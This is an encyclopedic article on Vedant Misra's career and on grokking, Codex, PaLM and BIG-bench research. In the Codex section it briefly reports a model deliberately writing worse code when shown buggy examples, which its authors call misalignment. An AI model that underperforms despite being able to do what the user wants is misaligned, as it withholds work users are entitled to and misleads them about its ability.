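# Vedant Misra: career and research on reasoning and generalization, from OpenAI to Google

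## Who is Vedant Misra, and how did the move from OpenAI to Google come about?

Vedant Misra is a machine learning researcher at Google who previously oversaw the Algorithms and Reasoning teams at OpenAI. Misra is probably best known in the field for a paper written with four OpenAI colleagues that introduced "grokking", in which a neural network memorizes its training examples, keeps getting new ones wrong for a very long time, and then starts getting them right. Misra also co-authored two Google papers in 2022, one on Minerva, a language model for mathematics and science, and one on whether models trained only on short problems can solve longer ones. Before joining OpenAI, Misra studied physics, researched how complex systems fail, and worked at a startup that wrote sales emails.

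On the Google Research staff page *Vedant Misra*, Misra describes the aim as finding out what large neural networks can do, and getting them to do more, as a way of understanding "the computational principles of intelligence". That could cover nearly any machine learning research. Misra's papers with short author lists are narrower, and much of their interest lies in the question of when a network has learned a rule and when it has only stored the examples.

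### Some terms

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters, most of which are also called weights. To train one, researchers give it examples and use an algorithm to adjust the parameters, in many small steps, towards values that give better answers. A language model is a network trained to predict the next token in a text, which may be a word, a piece of a word or some other symbol. Current language models use a design called the transformer, which relates the tokens of a sequence to one another. The transformer that Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) used in *Grokking* had about 400,000 parameters, not counting those that encode the symbols, while Google's PaLM, from the same year, had 540 billion.

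Researchers usually split their examples into a training set, which the network learns from, and a validation set, which they hold back to test it. Power and colleagues trained networks on a random share of the equations in an arithmetic table and kept the rest for validation. A network generalizes if it gives correct answers on examples it wasn't trained on, and it has overfitted if it reproduces the equations it has seen but does badly on the others.

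Two common ways to adapt a trained model to a new task are fine-tuning and few-shot prompting. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a narrower set of data, which changes its weights. In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few solved examples into the model's input, and the model continues from them with its weights unchanged.

### From Columbia to HubSpot

Misra studied subjects including neutrinos, black holes and the cosmic microwave background (faint radiation left over from the early universe) at Columbia University, according to *Deep Learning and the AI Innovations Driving the Future of Marketing*, Marketing AI Institute's write-up of a 2022 on-stage conversation. By 2010 Misra was working with the New England Complex Systems Institute (NECSI) in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

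In a system with many interacting parts, one failure can set off others in a self-reinforcing cascade. In *Vulnerability analysis of high dimensional complex systems*, Misra, Harmon and Bar-Yam (2010) sought a procedure for finding where such a system is vulnerable. They took methods modelled on the brain's pattern-recognition circuitry, which can find patterns at several scales in data with many variables, and tried them on data from Internet2, an American research network. The result was a general pipeline for identifying extreme events in complicated data. This is useful, but identifying an extreme event is not enough to predict which part of a system will fail next. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded the project, and Misra, Harmon and colleagues (2010) delivered the final report in April under the same title. Misra is listed first on both documents.

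The institute also worked on financial markets. Its publication list includes a report on short selling that Misra and three colleagues presented at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, in February 2010. The report concerned the uptick rule, which restricted short selling into a falling price from 1938 until the SEC repealed it in July 2007. Misra, Lagi and Bar-Yam (2011) then argued in *Evidence of market manipulation in the financial crisis* that the repeal had done damage. On November 1, 2007, trading in Citigroup shares rose unusually while the price fell. They interpreted this as a "bear raid", an organized attempt to drive a share price down for profit, and said the old rule would have prevented it.

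None of this work involved language. Misra turned to language at Kemvi, a company he founded. VentureBeat's *HubSpot acquires machine learning startup Kemvi to add automated research* places its founding in San Francisco in 2014. Kemvi was small; the technology news site Vator put its total funding at $1 million, from four named venture firms and a number of individual investors.

Kemvi's product, DeepGraph, crawled the web for blog posts, press releases, articles and SEC filings. It recognized events, such as a product launch or a new chief financial officer, from a headline or opening paragraph and entered them in a structured database. It then used the database to work out which companies a customer's sales team should approach and what the team should tell them. Finally, it automatically tailored each email to the recipient, so a large campaign could go out with no two messages alike.

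Misra told Vator that some campaigns drew responses from 15 to 20 percent of recipients on average, and occasionally from 25 to 30 percent, because the messages seemed researched and written by a person. These figures are better evidence of Kemvi's aim than of its results, because they come from a founder, cover only selected campaigns, and were given in the week the company was acquired. His only comparison was a remark that ordinary cold email does abysmally.

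HubSpot, which makes marketing and sales software, announced its purchase of Kemvi on July 25, 2017, without disclosing the price (HubSpot, 2017). It described Kemvi's founding team as coming from Columbia and MIT and having worked on machine learning for the Department of Defense, the intelligence community and the SEC. Misra's NECSI projects fit the defence and SEC parts of that description. HubSpot planned to close Kemvi as a separate company, build DeepGraph into its own customer database product and move Kemvi's customers to that product. Misra and a co-founder joined HubSpot's machine learning group.

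The sale also moved Kemvi's technology from outbound to inbound marketing. Kemvi had served outbound marketing, which means unsolicited approaches to strangers. HubSpot's business was inbound marketing, which tries to attract customers, mostly by publishing things they want to read. Misra told Vator that people do not like cold approaches and that the same software would do more good in messages they were glad to receive. At HubSpot, Misra went on to lead a team called ML Labs, whose job, according to Misra's description at Google Research, was to develop new machine learning products with language.

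### OpenAI, and the date of the move

Misra joined OpenAI after HubSpot. The evidence for the management role there is Misra's own statement on the Google Research website, which names the Algorithms and Reasoning teams but gives no dates. This is decent evidence that Misra held the job, but it doesn't show how many people Misra managed or how much of their research was Misra's own.

According to an unofficial profile, me.sh's *Vedant Misra*, Misra led ML Labs until 2019, was a research manager at OpenAI from 2019 to 2021, worked at X (the laboratory for long-shot projects at Alphabet, Google's parent company) from 2021 to 2023, and has been at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, since 2023. These dates may be unreliable, because the profile also dates the start of Kemvi to 2013, a year earlier than both Vator and VentureBeat do.

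The computer science bibliography dblp, on its page *Vedant Misra*, lists Misra as one of many co-authors on the July 2021 paper about Codex, OpenAI's model for writing computer code. This credit is evidence that Misra contributed to OpenAI's work at some point before the paper came out, but it does not establish that Misra was still there that July. Dario Amodei is also listed as a co-author, and he had already left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic by then.

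The other is the grokking paper of January 2022, which lists Power and the three other co-authors under OpenAI and Misra under Google, with a footnote explaining that Misra was at OpenAI when they did the work. Misra had therefore moved by January 2022, most likely in 2021. Misra is also a co-author of the PaLM paper of April 2022. A model of that size takes months to train and test, which also suggests that Misra had not just joined Google.

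Misra's time at X is the least certain entry in the chronology. The grokking paper lists Misra's affiliation as Google, and Marketing AI Institute described Misra in 2022 as working at Google. Misra may still have worked at X, since the two belong to the same parent company and people often use "Google" for both. Both the time at X and the 2023 transfer to DeepMind remain unconfirmed.

Misra's reason for leaving OpenAI is not publicly known. On the Google Research site, Misra lists the jobs in order but gives no reason for changing them. The work shows a good deal of continuity. Four preprints with Misra's name followed between April and July 2022: the PaLM paper, BIG-bench (a very large collection of tests for language models), Minerva, and the study of longer problems. The last two focus on reasoning, the subject of one of the teams Misra had overseen at OpenAI.

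### At Google since 2022

The Google Research page is a poor guide to what Misra does now because it is undated and lists no publications after 2022. Later evidence comes from the reports on Gemma, Google DeepMind's family of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (March 2025) lists core contributors, technical leads and advisers separately. Misra appears only in the general list of contributors, which names more than a hundred people in alphabetical order and doesn't indicate what any of them did.

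*Gemma 4 Technical Report* (July 2026) also lists Misra as a contributor without giving a role, and is the latest evidence of the connection with Google. Gemma 4 models range from 2.3 billion to 31 billion parameters and have a "thinking mode", in which the model writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. The contributor list doesn't show whether Misra worked on this mode, although me.sh gives Misra's field at DeepMind as reasoning. Like the Codex list, it also doesn't prove employment on the day of publication. me.sh also credits Misra with work on Gemini, Google's flagship line of models, but that credit is no better supported than the profile's dates.

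### Public statements

Misra's longest published remarks on where AI was heading come from the Vator interview of July 2017, about a month after the transformer was introduced. Misra expected that over the next five to ten years people would keep control of decisions while machines did more of the work of collecting information and producing text. This forecast has held up well. Misra also thought people would have to ask what creativity is, because most human creativity recombines things already seen, and generative models could already do that. Misra thought the harder questions would be what makes someone a person and how much people are willing to hand over to machines, but did not propose answers.

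Five years later, on stage with Paul Roetzer, the chief executive of Marketing AI Institute, Misra talked mostly about scale. Over the previous five years, Misra said, researchers had been able to take very simple methods, change them little, and make the models and datasets enormously larger, and the systems "just keep getting smarter and smarter". The example was GPT-2, whose 1.5 billion parameters had surprised people. Misra then described a common belief that such models could not reason and would struggle with mathematics and science in particular. The counterexample was Minerva, though Misra was one of its authors and so not a neutral judge of it. Misra's own research that year also found a limit to scale, because the paper on longer problems reports a failure that larger models did not fix.

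At the end of the conversation, Misra suggested that computers could take over much of people's mental drudgery and free them for creative work and problems they care more about. Marketing AI Institute, which organized the session, published a more guarded list of takeaways, including that economic disruption needs attention before any existential threat from AI, and that society must hold back bad actors who might use AI for deepfakes, new weapons or break-ins to secure systems. It is unclear how closely these takeaways follow what Misra said. No statement on AI safety in Misra's own words is known.

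## What did the grokking experiments at OpenAI find, and what explains them?

Power and colleagues built their tables of equations from operations that combine two elements into a third, such as addition. They trained the network on part of a table and tested whether it could fill in the gaps, as in a Sudoku puzzle.

The network received each element as an abstract symbol rather than as digits, so the symbols themselves didn't show that 12 comes after 11. It could learn about an element only from the equations that contained it.

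### From a small table to a large one

Arithmetic modulo 7 uses only the numbers 0 to 6 and replaces each result with its remainder after division by 7. For example, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3. There are seven possible numerators and six possible denominators (zero is excluded), so the full division table has 42 equations. Someone who has memorized half of the table can work out the other half only by learning the rule.

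The main experiment used division modulo 97, which has 97 × 96 = 9,312 equations. Half of them, 4,656, went into the training set. The transformer had two layers and a width of 128, so it represented each symbol as a list of 128 numbers. It had roughly 400,000 parameters, or about 86 per training equation, which is plenty for memorizing them.

Training accuracy was close to perfect before step 1,000. Validation accuracy stayed near chance, about 1%, until around step 100,000, and approached 100% only near step 1,000,000. By then, at the default batch size of 512 equations, the network had seen each training equation roughly 110,000 times.

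The validation loss, which measures how badly the network's probabilities miss the right answers, rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it began to fall, so anyone watching the usual warning signs would have stopped training early.

Power and colleagues did this run without weight decay, a training rule that steadily pulls weights towards zero, to emphasize how late generalization can begin. They used weight decay in most of their other experiments, so the thousandfold delay is a deliberately extreme case. Long delays were typical only when the training set was close to the minimum the network needed to generalize. With more data, training and validation accuracy rose closer together in time.

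### An experiment left running

The discovery seems to have been an accident. Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024) quotes Alethea Power saying in a September 2022 talk that the team had got lucky, "and by lucky, I mean forgetful". A team member had gone on vacation without stopping a training run, and automatic tests later showed that the network had become accurate on equations it had never seen.

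MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024) reports that Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards left some arithmetic experiments running for days rather than hours, found that they had worked, and then worked with colleagues to study the effect.

Misra may have been one of those colleagues, but neither account mentions Misra, and the paper doesn't list each author's contributions. Misra is named last of the five authors, a position that often goes to a supervisor in machine learning papers. That would fit Misra's role leading the Reasoning team, but the convention isn't consistent enough to confirm that Misra supervised the work.

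### Less data, more time

In most machine learning problems, a network trained on less data ends up less accurate. In these experiments, final accuracy stayed at 100% over a range of training set sizes, but networks trained on less data took longer to reach it.

Power and colleagues measured this on S5, the set of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Doing one rearrangement after another gives a third, and the full table of these combinations has 120 × 120 = 14,400 equations. When the training set held around 25 to 30% of them, removing another 1% of the table (144 equations) raised the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%.

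Going from 30% to 25% takes five such reductions, which multiply the time by between 1.4⁵ ≈ 5.4 and 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6. The time to fit the training set changed little by comparison, staying between 1,000 and 10,000 steps.

### What helped, what failed, and a circle

Weight decay helped more than anything else Power and colleagues tried. On S5, it more than halved the data the network needed, compared with most of the alternatives. Pulling the weights towards their starting values instead of towards zero also worked, though less well. They concluded that small weights suit these tasks, but that this explains only part of the benefit. Random noise in training also helped. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, had to fall within a roughly tenfold range.

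On some operations, the network did not generalize within the limit of 100,000 steps. It only memorized x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even when it trained on 95% of the table. A longer run might have ended differently, since the main division run had hardly begun to generalize by 100,000 steps. The network did generalize on a stranger-looking rule, which divides if y is odd and subtracts if y is even.

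For modular addition, they also took the weights of the output layer, one list of numbers per symbol, and flattened them into a two-dimensional picture. In some networks the symbols formed a ring, although the networks had been given no hint that the numbers wrap around. Repeatedly adding 8 traced a path around the ring. The ring was clearer in networks trained with weight decay.

### What a grokked network computes

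The ring turned out to be part of a working algorithm. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer they had trained on 30% of the addition table modulo 113. The model generalized after about 10,000 passes through the training set.

Their network adds numbers by adding angles. Modulo 7, for instance, one can represent 5 as five sevenths of a turn and 4 as four sevenths. Together they make nine sevenths, which points in the same direction as two sevenths, and 5 + 4 is indeed 2 modulo 7. The real network works in three stages:

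1. It converts a and b into sines and cosines of the angles wa and wb, where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k sets how many times the numbers wrap around the circle.
2. It combines them with the school identity cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and the matching one for sines.
3. It gives each candidate answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a+b−c)), which is highest when c is the right answer.

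A single frequency k isn't enough, because some wrong answer will always have a cosine of about 0.998, compared with 1 for the right one. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the results. A wrong answer that scores well at one frequency scores badly at others, so only the right answer gets a high total.

Strong evidence supports this reading. A sum of such cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Nanda and colleagues found that deleting any one of the five frequencies sharply reduced performance, while deleting everything else improved the loss by 70%.

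Once they knew the algorithm, they could look for it earlier in training. Up to about pass 1,400, the network memorized the training examples. From 1,400 to 9,400, the cosine circuit grew steadily while validation accuracy stayed poor. Accuracy jumped only between 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorized solution. On this account, the network learns the rule gradually, but accuracy rises suddenly because the memorized solution interferes with the rule until late in training.

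The result is probably also relevant to the original division run. Every non-zero number modulo 7 is a power of 3, so 2 × 6 can be written as 3² × 3³ = 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying numbers therefore means adding their exponents, and dividing means subtracting them. The same method works modulo 97, so for a network given only abstract symbols, dividing non-zero numbers modulo 97 is the same problem as subtracting modulo 96.

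Other networks learn different methods. Quanta Magazine reported that a team at MIT trained many networks on modular arithmetic and recognized about 40% of the resulting algorithms as variants of this algorithm or of a related one the team named "pizza". The team could not decipher the rest.

### Why memorization gives way

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, used the size of a network's weights to explain why it keeps changing after it answers every training question correctly. The network can still lower its training loss by raising the score of the right answer, and it usually does so by enlarging its weights. Weight decay counteracts this by penalizing large weights. If one circuit inside the network can produce the same scores as another with smaller weights, training will gradually shift strength to it.

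Memorizing becomes less efficient with every additional example, while a general rule stays equally efficient however many examples it covers. There should therefore be a critical training set size at which the two are equally efficient. Above that size, the network eventually groks, provided it learns the rule more slowly than it memorizes.

This led Varma and colleagues to predict that a network that has already grokked would go back to memorizing if it continued training on a set below the critical size. When they tested this, validation accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero, and the fall came at the same training set size whatever the strength of the weight decay. They called this "ungrokking". They also predicted "semi-grokking", a late rise to middling accuracy, close to the critical size, and found at least 6 clear cases in 200 runs. This second result is weaker, since they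 suspected that many of those runs would have generalized fully with more time. But few explanations of grokking have correctly predicted anything as odd as ungrokking.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, offered a related explanation based on the overall size of the weights, known as the weight norm. Plotted against this norm, the training loss is L-shaped, high for small weights and then flat and close to zero. The validation loss is U-shaped, with its lowest point at a moderate norm. A network that starts with large weights quickly finds a nearby solution that fits the training set. Weight decay then slowly reduces the norm to the point where validation loss is lowest, while training loss stays close to zero. Because the norm shrinks exponentially, the delay before generalization should be inversely proportional to the weight decay. For a transformer on modular addition, this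 held across about two orders of magnitude.

If this is right, grokking shouldn't be limited to arithmetic tables. Liu and colleagues produced it in image classification by using only 1,000 images of handwritten digits and starting from unusually large weights. They got weaker versions with film reviews and molecular properties. They also nearly eliminated grokking in modular addition by holding the norm of the weights at a small fixed value. These are good tests of the mechanism, but the need for such artificial settings may also explain why people rarely see grokking elsewhere. As of 2022, they had found no clear sign of it in large language models.

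### Grokking without weight decay

All of this leaves the main OpenAI run unexplained, because that run had no weight decay.

Nanda and colleagues' description of what a grokked network computes could hold regardless of how the network learned to do it. But their account of the final jump relies on weight decay, and their networks failed to grok without it or some other form of regularization, meaning any device that discourages overfitting. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete because it also relies on weight decay, and they suspect that the training procedure itself has a similar effect. Liu and colleagues predict that if a network starts with large weights and has no regularization, its weights will stay large. Yet the network in their molecule experiment grokked with weight decay set to zero, so they inferred that some implicit regularization must be at work.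 That may be true, but it explains little until someone identifies the source of the regularization.

An early proposed explanation was an instability in Adam, the optimizer OpenAI used in its run. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak and Littwin (2022) noticed that late in training, networks can cycle between calm periods and sudden disruptions, which they called slingshots. Without explicit regularization, grokking happened almost exclusively at the start of a slingshot.

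Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues traced much of the trouble to rounding in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025). A network usually turns its scores into probabilities with softmax, a function that takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the total. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding less than about 0.0000001 to 1 gives exactly 1. Once the right answer's score is far enough ahead, rounding removes the other terms from the total and the loss becomes exactly zero. The signal for improving the right answer also becomes zero, and learning stops. Smaller training sets are easier to memorize, so they reach this point sooner, sometimes before any generalization has begun.

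When Prieto and colleagues replaced softmax with a function that grows more slowly, networks grokked without regularization in settings where they had previously stayed at chance. The networks' weight norm rose substantially as they grokked, so a falling norm can't be necessary for grokking, though it may still play a role when weight decay is present.

They also proposed an explanation for the delay. Once every training answer is right, a network can keep reducing its loss by scaling up all its scores, which changes none of its answers. Most of each update goes into this scaling. When they removed that component from the updates, the networks generalized quickly, without the long period of overfitting. Of the explanations here, this one best fits the case of no weight decay, because it accounts for both the delay and the frequent failures, and the interventions support it. It explains less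 about why the rest of the update leads to the rule.

*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) traced the slingshots to the same cause. When the signal for the right answer rounds to zero, Adam's running estimate of the signal's size decays too. When the signal returns, Adam divides it by a tiny number and takes an enormous step. Rewriting the formula to avoid the rounding eliminated the slingshots. On x² + y² modulo 97 without weight decay, a spike cut the standard network's validation accuracy from 61% to 23%, while the corrected network reached 85%.

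So networks can generalize late without slingshots, though slingshots may still have helped in the original run. Barron and colleagues found that in networks with no weight decay but with LayerNorm, a common component that rescales activity inside the network, each spike acts like an accidental cut in the learning rate. The OpenAI run trained a standard transformer, which contains LayerNorm, using Adam and no weight decay. Slingshots are therefore a plausible contributor, but this is only an inference from the run's settings.

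A network can also generalize while keeping what it has memorized. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) replaced the answers to 35% of the training equations with random ones. With no regularization, their small networks memorized the wrong answers and still got close to 100% on the validation set. Separate groups of neurons handled memorization and generalization, and removing the memorizing neurons left validation accuracy high. With enough weight decay, the networks gave the correct answers even to equations whose training answers were wrong. Grokking can therefore happen through the late clean-up that Nanda and colleagues observed, but doesn't require it.

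A proof now supports the same conclusion for a much simpler system. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analysed a model with one weak but perfectly reliable input and many irrelevant ones. The model quickly fits the training set with the irrelevant inputs and only slowly learns to use the reliable one. With no weight decay, the delay is roughly proportional to

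1 / (2(1 − γ)ε),

where ε is the strength of the reliable input and γ is the number of irrelevant inputs per training example. With 360 irrelevant inputs, 400 examples and ε = 0.01, this comes to 500 units of training time. An input ten times weaker makes it 5,000.

In this model, weight decay lengthens the delay, and too much of it prevents the model from reaching the target accuracy. Weight decay usually has the opposite effect in the transformer experiments. The comparison is limited because this model is given the reliable input from the start, whereas a transformer has to construct its sines and cosines. But the proof shows that late generalization does not always need weight decay.

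### The question in 2026

Researchers still have no agreed general theory of grokking. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, calls it poorly understood but gives a formula for the wait before generalization when weight decay is weak: (1 − β)/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate, λ the weight decay and β the momentum, or how much of the previous update carries over into the next. Halving the weight decay therefore doubles the wait. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports the same inverse dependence on η and λ across an 84 × 90 grid of networks trained on modular addition. Both results agree with Liu and colleagues' earlier findings. But the predicted wait grows without limit as λ goes to zero, so these theories can't explain the OpenAI division run, which generalized without weight decay.

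Several mechanisms probably produce the same curve. In each, the network fits the training set quickly and learns the rule more slowly. The reasons the rule takes longer to learn, and what keeps the network progressing towards it, seem to vary with the optimizer, the starting weights, the data and the numerical precision. Gning and Dohmatob similarly note that similar learning curves can have different causes in their own model. A plot of accuracy against time is therefore weak evidence for any particular explanation.

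*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for working out what networks compute, treats grokking as the most complete demonstration of measuring hidden progress inside a network. It also notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier stages, so the measures are good for explaining a transition afterwards but much less useful for forecasting one.

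The timing of a measurement also matters, because someone who takes a single reading when accuracy jumps could easily mistake a temporary state for the final solution. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, tracked the effective rank of the weights that encode the symbols, which is roughly the number of independent directions they use. In simple networks, the rank at the moment of grokking was three to five times its value after much longer training, and the fall came at least 10,000 steps after accuracy had risen. Two settings with ranks of about 46 and 48 at grokking ended near 42 and 12. In transformers, the rank at grokking was 1.3 to 1.5 times the later value.

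More data does not always make networks generalize sooner. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, So, Lee and No (2026) trained small transformers to produce the score tables that biologists use to align two genetic sequences. The networks generalized in the fewest steps with an intermediate amount of training data, and larger sets slowed them down. Larger sets did not slow generalization on three-digit multiplication. Experiments on simpler rules suggested that small samples contain chance regularities that can help a network start learning a rule, and that these fade as the sample grows. The sharp drop in training time with more data that Power and colleagues measured on S5 probably holds near the minimum amount of data, and further from it the effect of extra examples depends on the task.

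## What did the large team papers on code and language models show?

Misra is also one of many co-authors on three papers about much larger models: the Codex paper (July 2021), the PaLM paper (April 2022) and the BIG-bench paper (June 2022). In the grokking experiments, the researchers could easily check whether a network had learned the rule because they knew exactly which equations it had seen. Checking this is much harder with a model trained on huge amounts of public text and code, and the three papers are as much about measurement as about the models.

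### What the author lists show

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the Codex paper by Chen, Tworek and colleagues, lists Misra 46th of 58 authors. It marks six as equal contributors, not including Misra. The 58 also include all four of Misra's co-authors on the grokking paper.

The affiliations also help to date Misra's move to Google. Five authors who had left OpenAI appear under their new employers, with a note that they did the work at OpenAI. Misra appears under OpenAI, so Misra was probably still there in July 2021 or had only just left.

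The PaLM paper has 67 authors, and dblp lists Misra 35th. In Google's announcement of the model, *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, Narang and Chowdhery (2022) thank Misra and dozens of others without describing Misra's role. They name the project's advisers separately, and Misra is not among them. The BIG-bench paper lists over 400 authors alphabetically by first name, so Misra's place near the end doesn't indicate how much Misra contributed. These three credits, like the later Gemma ones, don't show what Misra did.

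### Codex: grading programs by running them

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters on public code from GitHub. In May 2020 they collected Python files from 54 million repositories and filtered them down to 159 gigabytes. Models already trained on English text learned faster than models trained from scratch but, contrary to the researchers' expectations, ended up no better, possibly because there was so much code to learn from.

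Researchers had mostly graded generated code by how closely its text matched a reference solution. This is a poor test, because programs that look quite different can do the same thing, and changing one character can alter what a program does. Codex's correct and incorrect programs had heavily overlapping scores on BLEU, a standard measure of text similarity.

Chen and colleagues instead ran the programs. Their test, HumanEval, has 164 short problems. Each one gives the model the opening line of a Python function and a description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. Unit tests, an average of 7.7 per problem, then compare the function's output with the right answer on particular inputs. The team wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many existing ones, which a model could have memorized. They acknowledged that this doesn't guarantee that every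 problem is new.

The main score, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k generated programs passes all the unit tests. Generating exactly k programs per problem gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues generated a larger number n (they used 200), counted the number c that passed, and calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n, so the fraction is the share of those groups in which every program fails. With 10 programs, 2 of them correct, and k = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 groups, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them contain no correct program. The estimate is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78.

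A simpler method is to use the 20% pass rate directly and calculate 1 − 0.8⁵, which is about 0.67. This estimate is too low on average. For example, if a model writes a correct program half the time, and n = 2 and k = 2, the true probability of at least one success is 0.75. The two programs will include zero, one or two successes with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼. The simpler method gives 0, 0.75 and 1 in those cases, which averages 0.625. The formula above gives 0, 1 and 1, which averages 0.75.

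The percentages of HumanEval problems solved were as follows. GPT-J is an openly available model whose training text included some code.

| Model | 1 program | 10 programs | 100 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 11.6 | 15.7 | 27.7 |
| Codex, 12 million | 2.0 | 3.6 | 8.6 |
| Codex, 300 million | 13.2 | 20.4 | 36.3 |
| Codex, 12 billion | 28.8 | 46.8 | 72.3 |

GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model, solved none with one program. (The paper's abstract gives 70.2% rather than 72.3% for the largest Codex model with 100 programs.)

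The scores for 100 programs depend on having unit tests to find a program that works. Chen and colleagues tested a version of Codex with further fine-tuning on correct, self-contained functions. It solved 37.7% of the problems with one program per problem and 77.5% with 100. When they used the model's average confidence in its tokens, instead of the tests, to pick one of the 100, it solved 44.5%.

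Codex was also bad at following long instructions. Chen and colleagues built problems by chaining simple steps, such as converting text to lowercase or removing every third character. Each extra step cut the pass rate by a factor of roughly two to three. A human programmer who can combine two such steps should be able to combine any number, so Codex probably hadn't learned a general method for combining them. Misra later studied the same kind of failure in a paper on longer problems.

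Codex also wrote worse code when the prompt included examples with subtle bugs than when the examples were correct. This gap grew with model size, and adding an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. Chen and colleagues called this misalignment, meaning that the model could do what the user wanted but did something else. Their definition also requires that the model be able to tell what the user wants, which they assumed rather than tested.

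Later models have far surpassed all these scores. According to a note on OpenAI's web page for *Evaluating large language models trained on code* (2021), the company reused the name Codex in May 2025 for an agent that can work on many software engineering tasks in parallel.

### PaLM: more parameters and written-out steps

Google trained the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on 6,144 of its TPU v4 chips, which Narang and Chowdhery described as the largest TPU system anyone had used for training. The training data included web pages, books, Wikipedia, conversations and code. With few-shot prompting, PaLM beat earlier large models on 28 of 29 common English-language tests.

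The results on multi-step reasoning came from combining the model's size with chain-of-thought prompting, a form of few-shot prompting in which each solved example includes the working as well as the answer. The model then writes its own intermediate steps, called a scratchpad, before answering.

With eight such examples, PaLM solved 58% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. The previous best was 55%, from a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model that needed fine-tuning on 7,500 problems, an external calculator and a verifier to check its answers. Children aged 9 to 12, for whom the questions were written, averaged 60%.

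Narang and Chowdhery suspected that PaLM also benefited from splitting numbers into single-digit tokens, so the comparison with GPT-3 doesn't isolate the effect of size or the scratchpad. It does show that a general model could reach this level without fine-tuning on the task.

PaLM also matched the 12-billion-parameter Codex at few-shot coding after training on a fiftieth as much Python. Narang and Chowdhery took this as a sign that larger models need less data because they transfer what they learn from other programming languages and ordinary text. Their explanation seems plausible, though PaLM had 45 times as many parameters, so it needed less Python data but not less computation.

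PaLM soon became the starting point for Minerva. PaLM did better than the average person on a group of 58 BIG-bench tasks, and its average score on them rose by about the same amount each time the model size was multiplied by a given factor. But according to the PaLM paper's abstract, performance on many individual BIG-bench tasks improved steeply only at the largest size.

### BIG-bench and the sudden jumps

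BIG-bench collected problems that its authors believed were beyond the language models of the time. It has 207 tasks from contributors at 132 institutions, according to the abstract. *Toward Next-Gen Language Models*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, says that, among other criteria, a task had to make sense to people and be impossible for a model to solve by "memorizing the internet". The tasks included finding a winning chess move, guessing a film from a row of emojis and playing a part in a mock trial. For comparison, a team of people attempted the tasks and was allowed to search the internet.

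The models improved with size but still did badly in absolute terms and compared with people. Models of different designs performed similarly. Social bias usually increased with size when the context was ambiguous, though prompting could reduce it.

The most discussed finding was that performance on some tasks stayed near zero and then improved suddenly at some model size. Tasks that relied heavily on knowledge or memory tended to improve gradually and predictably, while the sudden improvements often came on tasks that involved reasoning or following an algorithm. In three-digit addition, for example, Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) reports that GPT-3 began to succeed at 13 billion parameters and LaMDA, a Google model, at 68 billion.

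Other researchers called these abilities "emergent". Jason Wei, who co-wrote the BIG-bench and PaLM papers, defines them as abilities that small models lack and large models have. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei adds that they are hard to predict by extrapolating from smaller models. If Wei is right, a developer could train a larger model and find it has a dangerous ability that smaller versions showed no sign of.

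### Does the metric create the jump?

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and only fully correct answers count. The expected score is then p¹⁰. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 as models grow, the score rises from 0.1% to 3% to 35%, which looks like a sudden new ability. The expected number of wrong tokens falls steadily over the same range, from five to three to one. A small test makes the jump look sharper, because a model that is right 0.1% of the time will usually score zero on 100 questions.

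This model assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false. But its predictions held up when they tested GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The jumps disappeared when they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance.

They then looked at BIG-bench and found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities Wei had identified there appeared under two metrics. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives credit only if the model rates the correct option highest. The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-bench tasks use those metrics. As a more direct test, they took tasks on which LaMDA's performance had seemed to jump and rescored it with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's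 probabilities are from the right answer. The jumps disappeared under this metric.

Schaeffer and colleagues also produced artificial jumps in image networks by choosing a suitable pass mark. They concluded that some reported emergent abilities were probably artefacts, but not that such abilities are impossible. The idea was not entirely new. The BIG-bench paper had already reported that a smoother measure of error did not jump, and had discussed whether the metric was partly responsible.

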